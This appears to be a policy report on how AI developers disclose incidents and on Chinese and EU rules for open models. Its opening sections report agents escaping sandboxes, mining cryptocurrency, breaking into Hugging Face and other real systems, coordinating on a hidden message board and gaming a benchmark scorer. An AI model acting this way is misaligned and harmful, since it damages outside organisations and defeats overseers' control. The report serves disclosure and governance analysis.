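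Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

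In the most striking case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall. It had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The team calls such behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. This account doesn't explain how mining cryptocurrency would have helped the agent earn a reward, though it may still be right.

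The account omits the dates, the number of runs affected and the version of the model involved. These gaps matter more because ROME is open, and if training rewarded the behaviour, the published weights might retain some of the tendency. The team responded by creating tasks with hidden security traps, and examples of an agent handling them safely, for later training. A company considering running ROME would want to know how often the behaviour occurred before and after that training.

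The same report describes ROCK, the team's sandbox software, as a secure platform that restricts each agent's network access. Yet the behaviour occurred "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". Developers considering ROCK would benefit from knowing whether it was running at the time and, if so, what failed.

The paper's account of the incident is little more than a page long and appears under a heading about training data. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on 7 March, more than two months after the paper's December date. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios' request for comment. Still, the team deserves some credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident that it could probably have kept quiet.

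### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

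Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible and was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

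OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that an alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

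OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, one day after making the connection. That was fast, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI added to its account over the next five weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
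| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' secret message board at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face also released a detailed technical post-mortem in late July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI revised one detail of its own account that month. It had first called the more capable model "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never intended to release it.

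The first account left out the warnings OpenAI had missed. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the notes or understand their significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

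The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The public first heard about the training incidents at Black Hat, 71 days after the agents reached the internet in May.

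OpenAI reported the software flaw behind the administrator access much faster, telling the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, the day after investigators discovered what the agents had done. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. But other AI developers also needed to know that agents were finding and using such flaws on their own, and they could not learn this from a private report to JFrog.

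The later reports gave those developers more information they could use. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Any developer that uses ExploitGym can now check whether its own agents start cheating when they meet a task they cannot solve.

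OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the model and restricted access to its weights. An open developer cannot do this after releasing a model's weights, so it has a stronger reason to search its training records for such behavior before release.

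### What METR and Redwood checked

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which had reviewed the gpt-oss tests, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. It estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

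OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its summary post of 26 August, although its technical report still emphasised the search for solutions. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, hiding the answers better would not have removed their reason to attack.

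OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement, though the researchers say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.

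They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements, supported by the security company CrowdStrike, which advised OpenAI and helped validate key findings. The account is easier to believe than most company statements because it makes OpenAI look worse.

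The researchers also had a reason to be gentle, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and the team worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers. They say this influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A company that can refuse future reviews has some influence over the current one, even if it never asks for a favourable result.

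METR has since called for more thorough independent investigations. The Decoder reports that these would look for the training runs that caused the misbehaviour and test whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the meantime, a developer could release the basic facts, as OpenAI did, provided it says which questions remain open.

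### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of these runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

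The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, the company that later tested Kimi K3. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another case, malicious software that Claude had written ran on 15 real systems.

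Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, three days before telling the public. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third when it published. Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might never have come to light. The disclosure is therefore better evidence of willingness to report bad news than OpenAI's first post, which followed an announcement by the victim. But Anthropic did not notice the earliest incidents for about three months, and it began looking only after another company's incident became public.

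Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what people intend. That description is reasonable for the misconfigured tests, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour poorly. In all four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript from the malicious software case, which involved a different model, Mythos 5. The Opus 4.7 transcripts would be better evidence of whether alignment failed, but Anthropic withheld them to protect the organisation. It was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts.

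Governments may hear about an incident long after it happens. The Australian government reportedly received notice on 10 September of access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier. Those dates do not show when the developer discovered the access, so the delay could come from slow detection, slow reporting or both.

### How the disclosures compare

| | Alibaba team: ROME | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organisations |
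|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Alibaba Cloud's firewall; the team then traced the cause | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on its own systems | Anthropic, in a search of old tests |
| Time to first public notice | Unknown, as the account gives no incident date | 5 days from the start of the attack to Hugging Face's notice; 10 days to OpenAI's | At least three months after the earliest incidents; 6 days after finding all three |
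| Did the developer tell affected parties first? | The account identifies no affected outsider | Yes, one day before its own notice, but Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Two of three; it had not reached the third |
| Where the account appeared | A section of the model's technical report | Blog posts, a conference talk and a 37-page report | A blog post |
| Detail | Behaviour and how the team traced it, but no dates or run count | Dated events, missed warnings, causes and planned fixes | Models, number of runs and a description of each incident, but no names of victims |
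| Outside check | None described | METR and Redwood, for part of the incident | Under discussion with METR at publication |

OpenAI's final account is by far the most detailed, but it appeared 46 days after the attack began. Anthropic published less but described all three incidents within a week of finding them. The ROME account explains how the team discovered the problem but, like Moonshot's exploit results for Kimi K3, it is easy to miss in a long technical report.

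### Why closed developers dominate the record

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved closed models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Closed developers may in fact have more incidents, since they have some of the most capable models and run very many tests. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents.

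ROME shows that such incidents don't require a leading model or a hacking test. It solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Its assigned tasks had not required the network activity that set off the alarms. If reinforcement learning on ordinary work can produce this behaviour, many developers of open agents could encounter it too.

Developers would also have to notice an incident before they could disclose it. The ROME team's first warning came from a cloud company's firewall, and a smaller developer might not have one that good. But large budgets did not ensure good monitoring at OpenAI, where staff saw parts of the problem for weeks, or at Anthropic, which had the evidence in its files from April. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its models become safer, so the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of both monitoring and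 safety.

Press attention distorts the count further. Hugging Face is well known, many developers depend on it, and it announced the attack itself, so reporters could cover the attack before OpenAI said anything. ROME's account was a passage in a long paper about training methods. Other open developers' reports may contain similar passages that journalists have not covered.

Closed developers may also disclose more. Anthropic's post is good evidence that at least one of them will report incidents that outsiders have not noticed. The ROME team did the same, so it is hard to argue that open developers as a group are more secretive. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern". One account from Alibaba can't establish a pattern for open developers either, especially since the companies differ in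 size, country and the kind of work their agents were doing.

Researchers could separate these explanations only if they knew how many runs each developer examined and what it counted as an incident. Anthropic's figures work out to about one affected run in 23,500, but they cover only cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet. OpenAI withheld some quantities as commercially sensitive. Its agents were also working together, so it would make little sense to count each one as a separate incident. The ROME team counted attempts to probe its own network, which Anthropic's figure would exclude.

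Laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents may eventually produce more comparable records. Developers could provide much of the information sooner by stating how many training and test runs they searched, what they looked for and what they found, even if nothing. The ROME team had already analysed its logs statistically to sort the unsafe behaviour into categories, so it could have published the number of runs in each category with little extra work.

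## China: draft AI laws and the national safety framework

Two groups of Chinese scholars have written draft AI laws that would require developers to look for security risks and disclose some of them. Neither draft is in force, and both leave the starting date blank. One draft, from 2024, excludes most open-source developers, while the first version of the other makes no exception for them.

### What the 2024 draft would require

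Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a 96-article law in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The seven drafters came from six universities and a government research institute. Article 9, one of the general principles, requires developers and providers to "assess and explain the safety risks of AI products and services". It does not specify who should receive the explanation, when, or in how much detail.

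Under Article 42, developers and providers must assess security risks before they offer a product and again after any significant change. The assessment covers bias, effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the protective measures work and suit the level of risk. Companies can do it themselves or hire someone else, and must keep the report for at least three years. Article 42 doesn't require them to publish the report or to assess what someone could get from the model after further training, which is the main question for open weights.

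Article 55 comes closest to a real duty to disclose. It covers developers and providers of "critical AI", which includes AI used in essential infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives or freedom, and foundation models (general models that others build on) above a size the draft leaves to regulators. Developers and providers that find a security risk must promptly notify whoever the law requires and disclose the risk to users.

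| Article | What the company must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess and explain safety risks | Not specified |
| 33 | Explain a product's limits and potential risks | Users |
| 42 | Assess risks before offering a product | Nobody automatically; the company keeps the report |
| 43 | Report major security incidents | The regulator |
| 54 | Assess critical AI at least once a year | The regulator |
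| 55 | Disclose security risks in critical AI | Users |

Article 55 has no equivalent of coordinated disclosure. If a company finds a serious flaw and needs two weeks to fix it, the draft does not specify whether "promptly" means the next day or the day of the fix.

### Why open-source developers escape these duties

Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. A developer could therefore publish a foundation model large enough to count as critical without having to give the people who download it a risk assessment, warning or incident report. Article 9's general principle of explaining risks would not apply either.

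The draft does not define "free and open-source AI". A strict definition would leave many open-weight models outside the exclusion because their developers keep the training data private or restrict how people use the model. GLM-5.3 would be a difficult case, since Z.ai gives the weights away but sets conditions for large companies that host the model.

It is also unclear how the rules apply to a company that both gives away a model and sells access to it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. The most natural reading is that the paid service remains covered. Moonshot would then have to warn its API customers about a newly discovered risk in Kimi K3, if K3 counted as critical, but would not have to warn a company that had downloaded the same weights. That company may need the warning more, because Moonshot can't fix the downloaded copy.

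A business that sells a service built on a free model would still be a provider under the draft. It would have to tell its users about potential risks, and Article 41 would require it to check open-source frameworks regularly for vulnerabilities. Article 33 would require developers to help providers explain the risks, but the exclusion removes that duty for developers of free open-source models. A small medical software company could therefore have to explain risks that depend on training data it has never seen.

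Under Article 90, anyone who makes, supplies or uses an AI system built on a foundation model is liable if they cause harm by breaking the law. The foundation model's provider shares that liability if it knew, or should have known, about the illegal activity and failed to act. An injured person could then claim the full amount from either of them. This shared liability does not apply if the foundation model is open source.

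The exception in Article 90 seems unnecessary for free models, since Article 95 already excludes them, so it would mainly matter for open-source models that someone charges for. The drafters may have wanted to be doubly sure that publishing a model would not make its developer responsible for everything strangers did with it. That concern is reasonable, but the developer can still disclose what it found in its own tests, and the draft doesn't require even that.

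Elsewhere, the draft provides that the state should support open-source communities and encourage companies to publish their code. An exclusion makes sense for a volunteer with a small project, but less so for a company that has trained a frontier model. The draft already has a category, critical AI, that could separate the two. Applying Article 55 to critical models whether or not they are open would affect almost no volunteers.

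### How the Model Law differs

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the other draft, which a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote in August 2023. The draft mentions open source only once, in an article encouraging universities, companies and others to build open-source platforms and communities. It has no exclusion like the one in Article 95. Its definition of a provider includes people who offer AI services to the public without a commercial purpose, so giving a service away would not exempt a provider from the law.

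Article 33 of the Model Law is closer to ordinary software security than anything in the 2024 draft. Developers must run security tests before release, publish advice on safe use, help users protect themselves, and make sure vulnerabilities are "remedied and appropriately disclosed in a timely manner". The article encourages outsiders to report flaws to developers, but it does not protect those outsiders from being sued.

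After a security incident, Article 34 requires the developer to tell the companies that offer its AI to users. Those companies must tell their users and report to the regulator how the incident happened, how far it spread, and what users can do. They do not have to tell users if they have effectively prevented any actual harm, unless the regulator disagrees. If the problem began during development, the developer must notify its other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it is solved.

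Most of this assumes a closed model, whose developer can reach its users and withdraw the product. The developer of an open model could post a public notice on the model's download page, but Article 34 does not mention that option.

The Model Law would also introduce a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Anyone developing or offering something on the list would first need a government permit, and the application would have to include a security assessment. Only legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could qualify. If a type of open model were on the list, an individual volunteer could not legally develop it. The government would learn about the model's risks from the assessment, but the draft does not require anyone to publish it.

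The Model Law's general penalties apply to violations of Articles 34 to 51, so they do not cover Article 33's duty to disclose vulnerabilities. A company that broke Article 33 could still have to pay for harm it caused, but the regulator could not impose the general fines, which in serious cases reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue.

### Lower liability in exchange for disclosure

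A law could reduce open developers' liability if they publicly explain what their model does and what security risks it carries. This would be a middle option between excluding them and giving them duties they can't carry out. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no such clause. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 may have one, but the idea is worth judging on its merits whatever their wording.

The deal would help a developer most when it has found something alarming. Article 89 of the 2024 draft lets an injured person claim punitive damages, in serious circumstances, from someone who knew about a significant safety risk and did not take the necessary measures. This discourages concealment, but it can also discourage testing, because a company that never runs a worst-case fine-tuning test has no record showing that it knew what the test would have found. If publishing the result reduced its liability, the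 company would have less reason to avoid testing.

Offering developers relief from liability in exchange for information only works if they would otherwise face some liability. The 2024 draft exempts open-source developers from its duties and from shared liability without asking for anything in return, so it gives up the most obvious incentive a legislature could offer for disclosure.

Both drafts offer leniency for good behaviour in general. Zhang and colleagues would let regulators reduce or waive a penalty for a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with investigators and corrects its mistakes. The Model Law treats a violation as minor, and exempts it from punishment, if the company's compliance system passes an evaluation. A company could meet either draft's conditions while disclosing very little to the public.

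#### What counts as an explanation

This kind of deal depends on how much a developer must disclose. If the general warning found in many model cards were enough, every developer would add one, and users would learn nothing new.

A useful explanation would identify the exact release, what the developer tested, how hard it tried to get past the safeguards, and what it found. It should also list the risks the developer didn't test for, since readers may otherwise assume the model doesn't pose them. It would have to appear where people who download the model will see it. A law should not reward a developer for leaving a dangerous capability out of the model card, as Moonshot apparently did with K3. If some details would help attackers, the developer could send those details to an authority and publish a summary.

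The developer should also have to keep the explanation current. If it publishes a thorough explanation at release, learns a year later that the model has a backdoor, and does not disclose it, the original explanation should not protect it from claims about the backdoor.

#### Who pays for a disclosed risk

Disclosure can change who pays for harm without preventing it. Suppose a developer warns that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in files, and a bank uses the model anyway. It seems fair for the bank to bear more of the loss, because it could have limited the model's access or chosen another model. But the bank's customers never saw the warning, so they should still be able to claim compensation, most obviously from the bank.

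A law should reduce a developer's liability much less for disclosing a dangerous capability than for disclosing a flaw. Suppose a developer discloses that its model can write working exploits, and a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital had no chance to turn the model down, and the criminal probably can't pay, so reducing the developer's liability would leave the hospital with the loss. The warning may have helped the hospital prepare, but much less than a warning about a flaw helps a company that can avoid the flawed model.

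The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues against special immunity for open-source AI. One reason to agree is that courts applying fault-based rules can already expect less of a volunteer than of a company that spent millions on training. Under the Model Law, developers can avoid liability for harm to people's rights by proving they were not at fault, and a clear warning would be good evidence of that. Adding immunity would mainly help careless developers.

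The best reply is that a lawsuit is expensive even for a developer who wins, and a volunteer might stop publishing rather than risk one. That justifies protecting small, noncommercial projects from claims about risks they have clearly documented, but it is a weak reason to protect a company that earns money from a model whose weights it publishes.

### The national safety framework

While scholars debated draft laws, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was writing the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a set of recommendations that came out on 14 September. The committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency's site 新华网, explains that version 3.0 keeps the basic approach of the earlier versions, which is to classify risks, then recommend technical responses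 and wider governance measures.

TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025, so English readers need to check which version a commentary is about. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. It appeared a year before version 3.0, so it is evidence about version 2.0 only.

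The Chinese text of version 3.0 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more sophisticated. It has separate guidance for model developers, application developers, operators and users. No heading in its Chinese or English table of contents mentions open-source developers or communities, so a developer preparing to publish weights would have to start with the general guidance on developing models and algorithms.

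TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) briefly addressed disclosure, recommending that companies "properly disclose the principles, capacities, application scenarios, and safety risks" of their AI. It also warned that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models people build from it. These points make a good case for open developers to publish what they know about flaws, but version 1.0 did not make that connection or explain what "properly" meant.

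In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on the national radio broadcaster's site 央广网, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak safety guardrails. Without those tests, a developer may disclose no backdoors only because nobody has looked for them.

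央广网 also quotes Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped write the framework, as saying that companies should assess themselves, third parties should check the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Another contributor suggested that industry associations tell AI customers and security companies about incidents. This could help a business that uses an open model and belongs to the relevant association, but it would be less useful to someone who downloads the model at home.

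#### What force the framework has

A developer can ignore the framework without breaking a law. China's foreign ministry described it as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But it may still influence companies. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, describes how the framework feeds into national standards, which lead to industry rules and then to companies' own procedures. The commentary adds that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in the drafting. A recommendation on disclosure could therefore become a practical requirement several years later.

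The framework also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. OhmyNews reports that these would have entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exemption from liability. A regulator could make risk disclosure one of those conditions, which would be a version of the deal described above. This would suit closed services better than open models, because a supervised trial needs a limited group of users and a developer can't limit who uses published weights.

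### The 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities

China has a binding rule on disclosing ordinary security flaws. The Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It must also fix the flaw and tell affected users how to protect themselves.

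Under the rule, anyone who wants to publish details of a flaw before a fix exists must assess the need with the product's supplier and inform both the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The rule also forbids giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher could therefore report a flaw to a foreign open-source project, but might not be able to tell an international body that coordinates warnings among many AI developers. Longpre and colleagues' proposal for shared reporting would run into this problem.

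The rule covers software as well as hardware, so it should apply to the programs that Chinese companies publish for running AI models. A flaw like the one in Ollama would clearly count. It is less clear whether the rule covers model weights. A backdoor in the weights fits the rule's purpose, but legislators wrote the rule for products with versions and patches. A dangerous capability fits poorly because it is not a defect in the model.

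The Model Law would have linked AI more clearly to the vulnerability rules, since it tells AI developers to manage vulnerabilities according to the relevant regulations. That could have caused problems for open models. A ban on publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed makes sense if a fix is coming, but a backdoored model may never have a clean version. Users would then depend on the exception for early publication to learn about a flaw the government already knew about.

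### The law developers face now

China still appears to have no general AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when version 2.0 of the framework appeared, observed that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI and had instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. The release of version 3.0 fits that pattern.

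China already has binding rules for generative AI services and synthetic media. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* also describes data security regulations, in force since January 2025, that require generative AI service providers to report a breach to the authorities within 24 hours. The 2025 article treated rules specifically for open-source AI as something China might still introduce.

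These rules mostly apply to companies that run a service, which can affect people who build on open models. In February 2025, for example, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform that offered small add-ons for an open-source image model. Users had created pictures of Ultraman, a fictional character whose image rights belonged to someone else. According to Just Security, the court gave weight to how the platform had adapted the model for specific uses, offered it directly to the public and earned money from the results. It held that the platform should have understood what its service was likely to produce.

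The case was about copyright, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a security flaw. But if courts applied the same reasoning to security flaws, a company that adapted an open model and sold the result would also have to understand the model's security risks, even though no Chinese AI law clearly requires the original developer to explain them.

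## The EU AI Act: an exemption that ends at systemic risk

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it is less lenient toward open-source developers than the 2024 Chinese draft would be. Releasing a model as open source exempts its developer from only some duties. The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of such models must address.

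The duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it and released it under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains which models count as general-purpose in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation, so fairly small open models can qualify. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not legally binding.

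### What open-source release removes

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 adds another for providers outside the EU:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), on request | Exempt | Required |
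| Explain the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Nobody automatically | Required | Required |
| Summarise the training content | The public | Required | Required |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Not a disclosure duty | Exempt | Required |

The exemption frees open-source developers from providing the documents that would be most useful for security, but they must still provide the ones that mainly help copyright holders. One of these, the training summary, does have some security value because it names the models that a new model derives from. For example, the French developer Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its small model Ministral 3 3B names the earlier Mistral Small 3.1. That helps with the "hidden heritage" problem that Chae and colleagues describe.

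The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that publishing the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model already makes it highly transparent. This argument is weak when applied to security, because people can't learn from the weights what the developer tested or found, as the case of Kimi K3 showed.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish information on the model's capabilities and limitations. This should arguably include the model's ability to write working exploits. But the guidelines set no standard for safety testing, so a developer that has never looked for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify with an ordinary model card.

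### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use to research or noncommercial work, bans redistribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Developers can still ask for credit and require people to share altered versions on the same terms.

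The exemption also allows safety conditions. A developer can verify users' identities, or restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires a security review for large hosts, would test this rule. Its revenue threshold resembles the user threshold that the Commission rules out, so Z.ai would have to show that the condition is a safety measure.

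Developers can sell optional support and extra features, but they lose the exemption if people can get the model only through the developer's own paid service. A staged release can therefore begin outside the exemption if the developer first sells API access and withholds the weights.

Mistral followed that sequence with its largest model, Mistral Large 4, opening a preview on 6 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 29 October. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the licence allows further training and commercial use but requires a separate commercial licence to offer the model as a service to others. That looks like a restriction the Commission doesn't allow under the exemption. If so, Mistral must provide the full Article 53 documentation for Large 4, even if the model presents no systemic risk.

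### Where the exemption ends

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when its total training computation exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

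A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget for computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not drop the classification because a model has safeguards, and this rule is especially sensible for models with open weights.

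Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Because the open-source exemption no longer applies, it must also produce all the documentation in the table.

Article 55 does not require the provider to publish its test results. The AI Office can request them, and the European Commission keeps what it receives confidential. An open developer must also inform companies that build on its model. It rarely knows who they are, so the obvious way to inform them is to publish the information. But the Commission's description of this information lists intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

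### Working out the threshold for Mistral Large 4

The Commission's guidelines offer a simple way to estimate the computation used to train a large language model:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only a fraction of them at a time. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives 49 billion active parameters, so the usual adaptation is to put that number into the formula:

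10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

The answer is about 32 trillion using the 52 billion active parameters that news.at takes from the model card, but 1.7 trillion using all one trillion parameters. The guidelines don't settle which parameter count to use for models of this type.

Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives active parameters for several rivals, which allows the same calculation:

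| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 93 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49–52 billion | 32–34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |

These figures are probably a little high, because the legal total also includes other computation that improves the model, such as generating private training data. Two small models in the Commission's own examples used 36 trillion tokens, so 34 trillion would not be unusual for a flagship model. Kimi K3 would reach the threshold with fewer than half as many tokens as those small models used, so it is quite likely to be over it. Even if it is, Moonshot could meet its duties under Article 55 without adding anything about safety to K3's public model card.

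Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens Large 4 was trained on. The EU's form for training summaries would not reveal the number either, since its highest option for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Large 4's legal status is also unclear because, according to news.at, Mistral's documents don't show how the company classifies the model.

Mistral has disclosed enough about its hardware for a rough estimate of its training compute. The guidelines allow developers to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed used. Mistral reported using 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Digi24's *Franța intră în cursa cu giganții AI din China*, citing a television report, gives 4,000 chips and two months of training. If the chips ran without a break for that long, each would have had to average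 roughly 500 trillion operations a second for training to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The Commission assumes almost exactly that speed for Nvidia's older H100 chip in one of its examples. Blackwell chips are considerably faster, so two months of continuous training would probably have taken Large 4 past the threshold. The chips may have been idle for part of that time, and training models like this one often uses hardware less efficiently. But Mistral was still training the model when it launched the preview, and that further computation counts too.

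Mistral could also have notified the Commission and argued that Large 4 is not among the most advanced models. At least five Chinese open models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index. But Large 4 scored 82% on one of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests, which Mistral called the highest result of any model. The comparison is less impressive because some closed rivals scored close to zero after declining tasks. Even so, it would be awkward for Mistral to promote the result while telling a regulator that the model poses no systemic risk.

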